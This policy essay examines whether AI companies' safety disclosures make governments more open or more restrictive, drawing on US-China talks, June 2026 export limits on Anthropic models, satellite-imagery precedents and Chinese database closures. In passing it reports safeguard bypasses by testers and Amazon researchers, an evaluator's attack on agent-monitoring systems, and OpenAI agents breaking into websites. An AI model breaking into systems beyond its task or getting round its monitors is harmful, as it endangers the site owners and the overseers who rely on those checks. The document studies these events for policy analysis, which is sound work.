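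Others find the evidence itself worrying. Laurie Chen reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had undermined the Western consensus that China was at least six months behind. K3 then came second in one independent ranking, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 fully hijacked a program in 4% of trials on a hard internal benchmark. Mythos Preview did so in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. Anthropic favours tighter limits on China, but the small gap between 4% and 6% suggests that an ability it had considered too dangerous to release in April was close to being freely downloadable by September.

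These findings are compatible with the benchmarks Qian cites. The British institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. Mowshowitz adds that monthly progress has increased, so a shorter delay need not mean a smaller gap in ability. Remler's argument about absolute danger does not depend on the gap. Qian makes a strong case against the claim that China is about to overtake the United States, but a much weaker one against the claim that Chinese models are becoming dangerous.

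The hardest fear to dispel is that China has strong models nobody outside the country has seen. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that it was "quite possible" that China had very good models in private. China's shortage of chips makes a large secret lead unlikely, but studying downloaded weights cannot rule one out. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a scenario in which laboratories and ministries keep a Chinese equivalent of Mythos to themselves, and outsiders hear only rumours. In July, according to CNAS (2026), China's Commerce Ministry discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to their best models, which made that scenario easier to imagine.

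## Does corporate disclosure make it cheaper for states to disclose more?

Nobody can study a model whose existence is secret, so a government may still fear that a rival country is hiding strong AI, however much companies disclose. The rival's government could address that fear by saying more about its own work. One reason to expect it to do so is that companies have already revealed part of what it would be confirming.

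When Anthropic published its test results for Mythos Preview, Beijing learned that the model could attack weakly defended networks by itself. If the White House had confirmed this a week later, Chinese planners would have learned nothing that helped them copy the model or defend against it. The trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe barely applies to information a rival already has. By this reasoning, every system card or risk report makes an official statement on the same subject less risky, and governments should become more open as their companies do.

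When a company has already disclosed a fact, a government gives away less by confirming it but also gains less. A rival that is already 95% sure of the fact can become at most five percentage points surer. To reassure anyone, the government has to add something the company could not. It might add credibility, if the rival suspects the company of exaggerating or hiding bad results. It might establish that the published models are the best the country has. Or it might describe its own secret programmes. Corporate disclosure helps most with credibility, because official testers can repeat a company's tests. It helps much less with showing that no better models exist, because that requires opening the places where they might be. It hardly helps at all with secret programmes.

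Agencies can also have reasons not to confirm what is already public. In 1975 American newspapers revealed that the CIA had used a ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine, but the agency refused to confirm or deny it. Its director, William Colby, worried that an official admission would force Moscow to respond, as Eisenhower's admission about the U-2 spy plane had in 1960. And if a government confirmed every harmless report, its silence about the next one would be revealing.

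### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a state is running a hidden programme to build frontier AI (all figures in this example are invented). A state without a programme always denies having one, and a state with a programme denies it nine times in ten. Of 100 such states, the 80 without a programme all deny having one, and so do 18 of the 20 with a programme. So 18 of the 98 denials are false, and a denial lowers the rival's estimate only from 20% to about 18%.

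Now suppose the state lets inspectors in. An honest state always passes, while a hidden programme would escape notice three times in ten. Six of the 20 guilty states pass along with the 80 honest ones, so the estimate falls to 6 in 86, or about 7%. In general,

estimate afterwards = pr / (pr + 1 − p)

where p is the rival's first estimate and r is the chance that a state with a hidden programme would produce the same evidence. The rival learns a lot only when r is low, meaning that a guilty state would find the evidence hard to fake.

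| Evidence | r | Estimate, starting from 20% | Estimate, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare denial | 0.9 | 18% | 78% |
| Denial by a government that fears exposure | 0.5 | 11% | 67% |
| Inspection | 0.3 | 7% | 55% |
| Inspection with full company accounts of chips | 0.1 | 2% | 29% |

Corporate disclosure could matter in the second and fourth rows. Company staff, journalists and published documents could contradict a government that lies about AI, so the government may prefer to say nothing. And if companies published how many chips they owned and what they used them for, inspectors would know how many were unaccounted for and could concentrate on those. In both cases corporate openness makes lying harder, which seems more valuable than making it easier to tell the truth. But the leading American companies publish almost nothing about their computing power.

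In the last column, a rival that already believes in the hidden programme still thinks it more likely than not to exist after a clean inspection, so the most frightened government is the hardest to reassure. The unease Qian found in Washington fits this pattern.

### Why a rival discounts official statements

The claim that a guilty state would nearly always deny its programme has a basis in theory. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why states fight when a deal would leave both better off. He imagines two players dividing $100, either of whom can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects $30 from fighting, and both prefer any split that gives them more than that. But if each is certain of winning, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split can satisfy both.

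Both states would gain by comparing what they know, but Fearon argues that they often don't because they have reasons to mislead. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it because a rival that knew its capabilities could prepare against them. He shows that, in a simple model of bargaining, announcements that require no sacrifice don't change the risk of war. If a rival demanded less after hearing a tough statement, every state would make one, so the rival would learn nothing from it.

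His main example of hidden strength is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. It was willing to compromise, but Russia made no real concessions to a country it thought would not dare to fight. Announcing the quality of its army would not have helped Japan, because the Russians had no reason to believe the claim.

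Fearon argues that a statement is informative only if it is costly in a way that would deter a bluffing state from making it. His examples include mobilising troops, signing alliances, and making promises that leaders would be punished for at home if they broke them. These mostly show that a state is willing to fight. A state that wants to show it has no secret AI programme needs a signal that would be costly only if it had one. Admitting inspectors is such a signal, provided they learn little else. Fearon also allows that states can build a reputation for honesty if they deal with each other often enough, which is a reason for publishing small facts regularly, including some inconvenient ones.

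Accurate information might still not be enough to prevent war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two causes of war to a race for superintelligence. One is the hidden information described above. The other, which the essay presents as more serious, is that states cannot bind themselves to a deal. A state that knew exactly how far ahead its rival was might attack because of that knowledge, since the rival could not bind itself to behave well after winning.

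### When states choose to show their strength

Governments sometimes reveal secret capabilities, mostly to impress. A weapon that depends on secrecy brings no political advantage if nobody knows about it, but revealing it lets an adversary prepare. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* finds that, in long peacetime rivalries, states are more likely to signal a capability when they could duplicate it, presumably because losing it then matters less, and when they doubt that the adversary could find a countermeasure.

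These conditions would lead a government to treat different facts about AI differently. Several American companies have models with strong hacking skills, and a rival can't remove those skills by knowing about them, so Washington would lose little by advertising them. But a software flaw that an intelligence agency has found is useless once the other side repairs it, so the agency would keep quiet. Reports about how a model works carry another risk, because a rival may copy what they describe. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange about Green and Long's article, discusses that danger.

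Mahnken writes in *Selective Disclosure*, a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, that a state may also disclose part of a capability so that competitors waste money defending against something they only half understand. A rival that knows this will read even a true official announcement about AI with some care.

So under this theory, governments have reasons to reveal strength but few reasons to reveal the weakness or restraint that would reassure rivals. Companies have also reduced the need for official displays of strength. Anthropic's announcement about Mythos Preview worried Beijing without White House involvement. On this subject, corporate disclosure may replace state disclosure rather than encourage it.

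### Satellite images as a precedent

Private companies have opened up a field of state secrecy before. Until the 1990s, governments had nearly all the detailed photographs taken from space. American companies then began selling similar photographs, and officials found they could use these publicly without exposing their own satellites.

In April 2014 NATO published satellite images from the American company DigitalGlobe that showed Russian forces gathering near Ukraine. Russian officials said the pictures dated from exercises the previous summer. DigitalGlobe confirmed the recent dates, and NATO released more images. Using a company's images gave NATO a source that outsiders could question, which a government cannot easily provide on its own. Releasing a government's own images can also reveal what its satellites can do. In August 2019 Donald Trump posted an unusually sharp picture of a failed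 Iranian rocket launch, and amateur satellite watchers soon worked out which secret American satellite had taken it and how much detail it could see.

In the summer of 2021, researchers at the Middlebury Institute used satellite images from the company Planet to find about 120 missile silos under construction in a Chinese desert. The Federation of American Scientists found a second field a few weeks later, and a third came to light in August. US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, had already warned about Chinese expansion in general terms, and it said publicly that people were now discovering what it had said all along. In November, the Pentagon's annual report on China's military described at least three silo fields. This sequence fits well with the argument that states give away less when they disclose what others have already revealed. Once private analysts had published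 the locations, the Pentagon could be more specific without revealing how it knew.

But the Pentagon was describing China's silos. Commercial imagery made it easier for American officials to reveal what a rival was doing, which they had good reason to publicise. The imagery did not lead China to explain the silos, so this case is weak evidence that governments say more about themselves when outsiders know more.

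Nuclear warheads are a better example of public information making it easier for a state to disclose more. In 2010 the United States declassified the size of its stockpile, 5,113 warheads, after the Federation of American Scientists had spent years estimating it and come within about 100. The exact number gave an enemy planner almost nothing new, although the government now stood behind it and could be embarrassed if it proved false. China did not reciprocate. The Trump administration stopped publishing the figure and the Biden administration resumed in 2021, so disclosure remained a political choice even though it revealed little.

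### Limits on selling images

The American government can order a licensed satellite company to stop collecting or distributing images when national security requires it, a power known as shutter control that dates from a 1994 presidential directive. For decades the government avoided formally invoking this power and used other means. When the war in Afghanistan began in 2001, it bought exclusive rights to images of the country taken by Ikonos, then the sharpest commercial satellite. In March 2025 it briefly cut Ukraine off from commercial images that the American government had paid for.

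The Kyl-Bingaman amendment, which Congress passed in 1996, writes the marginal-cost argument into law. It forbids American companies to sell images of Israel that are more detailed than those available from commercial sources elsewhere. For years regulators set the limit at two metres, which made smaller objects hard to make out, while foreign companies began selling much sharper images. Archaeologists who wanted better images of the region pointed out that the law's test now allowed them, and in 2020 regulators lowered the limit to 40 centimetres. The same year, new rules for satellite licences put the lightest conditions on companies whose images were much like those that foreign competitors could already sell.

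In that field, restrictions loosened because foreigners could supply the same thing. But nobody abroad can publish the test results of an unreleased American model, so Washington would have far less reason to think it pointless to limit what AI companies say.

### Official tests of companies' models

Governments have published a good deal about AI since companies began to do so, and much of it repeats the satellite pattern. Two examples concern the other side's AI. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind the American frontier depended on DeepSeek releasing the model's weights. The September advisory on distillation followed months of similar accusations by Anthropic and OpenAI, and named more companies than they had.

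Britain's AI Security Institute comes closer to what reassurance would need, because it tests an ally's models with the companies' consent. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covered more than 30 models and mostly described general progress. In 2026 it published results for particular models, including how far Mythos Preview got in a simulated attack on a company network. Because companies choose whether to give the institute access, it probably could not have named an unannounced model, so Anthropic's announcement made the Mythos Preview results possible to publish, not just easier.

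The institute's results add credibility that a company can't give its own claims, especially when they are as unflattering as those from the institute's simulations of Astra. Its testers can also see things that ordinary customers can't. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British institute and CAISI non-public versions of their safety filters. The testers found several ways around them, including disguising requests in code and using general-purpose tricks that worked on any subject, and the companies used these findings to strengthen the filters.

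Chinese officials have more reason to believe a result from the British institute than one from Anthropic, but perhaps not much more, since Britain is a close American ally. The institute's reports describe how strong a company's model is when it arrives, but not what British or American intelligence agencies do with it afterwards, which is what worries Chinese officials most. The White House later asked for new models to be withheld from the institute, which shows how easily the arrangement could shrink.

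### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's plan to place outside evaluators inside the company, according to the news agency ANI. Charnock and colleagues report that in an earlier trial of a similar arrangement, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

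Evaluators with this kind of access could do a lot to establish whether a single company's disclosures are complete. They would know about internal models such as Anthropic's Model 2 and could say publicly whether the company had described them fairly. They could keep methods and security details confidential, much as the sensor in the missile treaty did not reveal the design of permitted weapons. In the example above, a company that hid a much stronger model would find it harder to pass.

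The evaluators would not see inside government laboratories. A state could add a declaration that it had trained nothing more capable than the models they had seen. If the declaration were accurate, the state would give up little by making it, but a suspicious rival would still have no evidence that it was true. To support it, the state would have to let the evaluators into its own facilities, or at least show where its advanced chips were. The companies' pledges do not oblige it to do either. Beijing would trust a team of evaluators that included Chinese researchers more than an all-American one, but an order like the one in June, which covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff, would shut those researchers out.

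### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The talks between the United States and China are the most direct test of whether states disclose more when companies do. Officials met in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden, and the two governments agreed to resume talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials said the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That prospect gives Chinese officials as much reason to say little as it gives Americans to attend.

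The first exchange took place in September, alongside trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called it candid, in-depth and constructive. Days later in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also set up a regular dialogue, which was to meet again by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

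Corporate disclosure probably helped to put incidents on the agenda for US-China talks. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* traces the new concern about out-of-control agents to OpenAI's admission that its own agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. It also quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Fearon would distrust a phone call saying so, because a government could make the same call if the attack were deliberate. The call would be easier to believe if the company had published an account of what its agents did, with records that outsiders could examine.

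Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The argument that corporate disclosure makes it easier for states to disclose more is strongest here. American companies already describe many of their tests in system cards, so American officials could explain them to Chinese counterparts while revealing little new. But Chinese companies rarely publish tests for dangerous abilities, so an honest exchange would reveal more about China than about the United States. When one country's companies are open, the other country's officials can therefore become more reluctant to share, since they would be giving away more.

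Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person taking part (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The agreement concerns how states use AI, the subject company documents reveal least about. It did not result from corporate disclosure, and it is a weak form of state disclosure. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi saying only that AI should always remain under human control. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans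 in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or what counts as a major operation.

The wording still has some value. A public commitment would embarrass the leader who made it if it later proved false, and it could lead to more detailed rules. But a state that had already handed such decisions to machines could have made the same statement, so a rival should change its estimate very little.

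The incident channel could require both governments to disclose more. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed what the November round should settle. The two sides would first agree on what counts as a serious risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what would happen if one side failed to report. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the account that federal cooperation might be slow but that California could go first, building trust and a framework for others to adopt. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed the next round for 27 November and were preparing for it through their trade negotiations.

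Public accounts of the meetings up to late November describe principles, procedures and plans, but give no figures on either country's models, chips or military programmes. Even if the American government wanted to share such information, it may not have it. In *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素*, an opinion article in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, 李 and 赫德林 argue that the channel depends on facts that companies do not now supply. No federal law explicitly requires an AI company to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and two bills that would change this have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September sets no reporting deadline. California requires some incidents to be reported to its disaster agency, which may pass the reports to Washington but doesn't have to. If an American company's AI agents broke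 into a Chinese system, the White House might have no information to give Beijing until the company chose to report the incident.

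## Are governments pushing back against corporate openness?

The opposite claim is that when companies say more about their AI, governments respond by restricting what they may say. Several events since 2023 seem to support this, but they differ in kind. A government can limit who may use a model, for instance by requiring a licence to serve foreigners. It can also limit what people may say or read about AI, by classifying test results or closing a database. And a company can keep quiet for its own commercial reasons. A limit on use is weak evidence for the claim, because it can leave what the public knows about the model unchanged, and may even add to it if the company publishes its side of the argument.

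Companies sometimes withhold information for commercial reasons, which outsiders can easily mistake for censorship. There is no sign that any government told OpenAI to leave the model's size and training compute out of its GPT-4 report. In September 2024, OpenAI also decided to show customers only a summary of the reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, citing competitive advantage among its reasons. The full reasoning would have been excellent material for distillation. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, closed while giving away smaller ones, apparently by its own choice. Governments can also come to want the same secrecy, as the White House did when it took up the complaints about distillation, and outsiders then can't easily separate the government's motives from the company's.

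### Nuclear tests without published results

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains America's nuclear warheads, has tested Anthropic's models since 2024 to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said it does not publish the results. The company may not know them in much detail, because the NNSA gives it only high-level metrics and guidance.

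This secrecy is much older than AI. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government used the Act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although its author had never had access to classified documents. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar material. A detailed score from a test of an AI model could also show which steps of a weapon design the testers consider difficult, or which of the model's answers were right.

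Neither corporate openness nor any particular model's ability caused this restriction. Anthropic withholds good and bad results alike, so a foreign reader can't infer anything from a missing one. The CIA refused to discuss harmless reports for the same reason. The drawback is that Anthropic can't reassure anyone by publishing a good result. It can still describe its defences. In August 2025 it announced a filter, built with the NNSA, that separated worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests.

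### What happened in June 2026

The "June restriction" and the "suspension of Fable 5" refer to the same event. The Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Donald Trump signs an executive order on voluntary government review of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
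| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence before any foreigner can use either model, and Anthropic disables both |
| 26 June | The department exempts certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the rule for Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown gives the two legal grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a power to put temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and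 the other covers goods at risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds were weak. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

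The letter limited who could use the models, but there is no sign that it limited what Anthropic could say. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, gave the time the letter arrived (5:21 p.m.), described what the company believed the government's concern to be, and argued against it. The government, by contrast, did not publish the letter, and Tech Policy Press observed that the public knew its scope and rationale mostly second-hand.

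The department acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several could find the same flaws, and all eight it tried, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code.

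The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known. Another explanation, reported from a single source, is that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, the defence secretary publicly celebrated the new restriction, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* therefore warns that measures presented as risk control can also serve as political leverage over companies.

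If weaker models could do the same things, the technique itself doesn't explain why the government acted against this model. Officials were more likely concerned about the abilities they thought the safeguards were holding back, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model and Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement of the withdrawal of the restrictions, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, supports this reading. It cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that a controlled product ends up with a prohibited user. The model's abilities were therefore probably the main cause, though politics may have played a part. The government had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch, so officials did not depend on Anthropic's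 public documents to know what the model could do.

Disclosure did contribute in a narrower sense, because the trigger was a report by outside researchers. If one reported bypass can take a product off the market within hours, companies have a reason to stop inviting outsiders to look for bypasses. Anthropic instead opened a scheme for researchers to submit them and began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would rate how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how easy it is to find. If governments adopted a published scale, foreign readers could roughly predict when Washington would intervene.

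As it restored access, Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and a chance to see its misuse reports before publication. Those reports describe how foreign states use Claude to hack and spy. Officials don't get a veto, but seeing the reports early lets American agencies ask for changes before those states can read them.

### Secret reviews before release

The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a separate process that is meant to be voluntary. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified way to measure models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners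 get it. The order rules out any reading that would require a licence.

According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14. The voluntary process was stricter in practice. On 26 June, while the restrictions on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI called this a short-term step.

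The agencies finished the framework by its August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). By then a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for its release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the large companies had read the rules while developers of open-source models had mostly been left out of the preview.

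A system that classifies test results could eventually lead to hacking tests being handled like nuclear weapons tests, with the government testing models and nobody publishing the scores. That had not happened by September, when OpenAI published Astra's Critical rating and its ExploitBench results after the framework was complete. The order's nondisclosure terms apply to the government's access to a developer's model, so they mainly protect companies from leaks by officials. Washington also has no power over system cards like its shutter control over satellite images. Its export rules generally don't cover information that is already public, so another letter from the Commerce Department would do little to restrict a published card. It could more easily restrict a confidential Model Report sent to Brussels.

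The U.S. government is publishing less about its own AI tests. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI, the agency that had tested DeepSeek and Kimi models, had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking why in August. Officials had also recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Nobody has explained why the agency stopped publishing. It may be deliberate policy, but the agency has had no permanent director for months, has lost staff and receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Foreign governments have lost an official check on American companies' claims, and the American public no longer gets the agency's tests of Chinese models.

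Companies are still making promises to the White House that don't require them to publish anything. In September's voluntary accord, they agreed to internal controls, outside audits and review by a board committee. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials and companies agreed in December that the companies would hire auditors by the end of the year and hold the first committee meetings by 31 January 2027. Neither milestone requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

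### China's databases

The best evidence that openness can provoke a government comes from China in 2023, although it has little to do with safety documents. American researchers had been using China's public records to study its military's AI purchases. In June 2022, for example, CSET published a study of military procurement records in which nearly all the AI chips it could identify were American designs. Four months later, the US government restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

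In spring 2023 foreign subscribers began to lose access to Chinese databases. CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic papers, cut off parts of its collection, including dissertations and statistical yearbooks, for some universities abroad. Services that hold company records also became harder to access. In May the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the restrictions were partly triggered by American think tank reports on sensitive subjects, including some by CSET.

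Beijing objected to the disclosure of these records only after foreigners drew embarrassing conclusions from them. Most of the records were written for suppliers, investors and scholars, and Beijing closed them to foreigners while leaving Chinese readers with access. The closure was only partial, and the Jamestown Foundation later traced the Chinese army's use of DeepSeek largely through procurement records.

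### China's plans for its best models

On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. According to *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026), which summarises the report, officials were holding talks with Alibaba and other companies, and were also discussing whether to use the national security law against people who steal or leak Chinese AI technology. Access limits would restrict who can use a model, while the threat of prosecution would make Chinese engineers more careful about what they say, perhaps including in research papers.

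The report came a week after Fable 5 returned to the market, and Zafar links the Chinese discussions to Washington's tighter control of leading models and to Beijing's fear of Mythos. The models' abilities and the American example therefore probably prompted the discussions. Chinese companies' disclosures are an unlikely cause, because the companies publish so little about safety.

Limits on access would still deprive foreign governments of a lot of information, since most of what they know about Chinese models comes from the published weights. American officials could no longer run the kind of test they used to estimate that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind.

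Beijing had not visibly pushed back against corporate openness by mid-July. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to release its weights by the 27th. The next day Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China. He also called for laws, monitoring and early warning to deal with AI's risks, according to ChinaTalk. Compliance Week notes that Beijing would need to add little to its existing rules, because it published controls on releasing AI services in 2023. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) relays the view that Beijing might change course if someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests.

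### Z.ai's list of software flaws

Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, set up a public ledger of software flaws found by GLM-5.3, which it said listed only flaws that were already public. It later removed the ledger, and its website now says it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Homeland Security News Wire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* infers that the government may stop Chinese laboratories from disclosing information even when they want to.

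The inference is reasonable, but nobody has shown that an official gave an order. Z.ai may have acted on its own to avoid trouble. Since 2021 Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and have barred people from passing undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In 2022 Microsoft suggested that these rules were helping Chinese state hackers, who had begun using more previously unknown flaws. If the government was behind the ledger's removal, it was controlling disclosures it already regulated. The model's ability mattered mainly because it could find many such flaws.

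### Governments that want to know more

Other governments have been demanding more information from companies. California and New York have passed disclosure laws, and the European Commission has questioned more than 30 companies. OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry for how the company handled agents that had entered government websites, and accepted that it should have told the Australian government sooner.

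In the United States, the White House wants to override state laws that require publication, but Congress has asked the government's testing agency to publish more. Companies have sometimes asked for firmer rules too. In an essay shortly before the June letter, Dario Amodei argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

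These demands are more like the restrictions than they first appear, because governments mostly want the information for themselves. The EU's Model Reports and California's summaries on internal models are confidential, and the American order gives officials early access under nondisclosure terms. China's 2025 rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not necessarily to the public. A rival government gains little from these channels unless it can break into them.

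The table sorts the cases by the kind of limit and by what seems to have caused it.

| Case | Kind of limit | Likely main cause | Part played by disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear tests | what people may say | the subject, under a law older than AI | none |
| June 2026 letter | who may use a model | fear of the model's hacking ability, perhaps with politics | an outside report of a bypass triggered it |
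| GPT-5.6's limited release | who may use a model | probably the models' hacking ability | none known |
| Unpublished review framework | what the public may read | unexplained | none known |
| China's databases, 2023 | who may read records | foreign research that used them | main cause |
| China's talks on its best models, 2026 | who may use a model, and penalties for leaks | the models' abilities and the American example | none known |
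| Z.ai's ledger | what a company may say | existing rules on software flaws | main cause, if the state intervened |

None of these cases shows a government silencing a company because of something in a system card or safety framework.

### Do restrictions make anyone safer?

The best argument for limiting use is that it gives defenders time. If a model can find flaws faster than people can repair them, it makes sense to let defenders have it first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The June letter fitted this argument badly because it cut off defenders along with everyone else. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes a researcher who reviewed the Amazon findings and thought the prompts were ordinary questions that defenders would ask. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticises officials for using export controls, which outsiders cannot easily review,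 instead of the voluntary process they had announced ten days earlier.

Limits on use may also fail to stop a model's capabilities from spreading. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the June letter with American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s. Those controls failed because people could copy software and publish the methods, and Washington had largely dismantled them by 2000. When the United States kept the power to deny its satellite navigation to others, Europe, Russia and China paid for their own systems. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, expects foreign customers to turn to Chinese open-weight models because no country can suddenly switch those off. This is a strong argument against repeated surprise bans, but it doesn't rule out a short delay announced in advance.

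The encryption dispute also shows how a limit on use can become a limit on speech. American rules treated the publication of encryption code as an export, so Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, needed a licence to publish a program he had written. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. If the Commerce Department argued that a detailed description of a model is controlled technology, it would probably face the same challenge.

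Computer scientists have long objected to "security by obscurity", the hope that a system is safe because attackers don't know how it works. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military codes, argued that a good system should stay secure even if it falls into enemy hands. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply this tradition to AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They accept that hiding a well-built system can make an attack harder, but they object to relying on secrecy as the main protection because it creates false confidence and keeps away people who would find the flaws. A flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and publishing it teaches other designers what to avoid.

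Like California's expert report, Hall and colleagues describe coordinated disclosure, in which the developer hears of a flaw before the public does, rather than asking for everything to be public at once. This approach suits AI safeguards. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's filters, and within three weeks Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Coordinated disclosure suits Z.ai's ledger too, since a list of public flaws gives attackers little they couldn't find elsewhere. A state database could also work this way if the state promptly passed every finding to the people who can fix it. Hall and colleagues also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix what they find.

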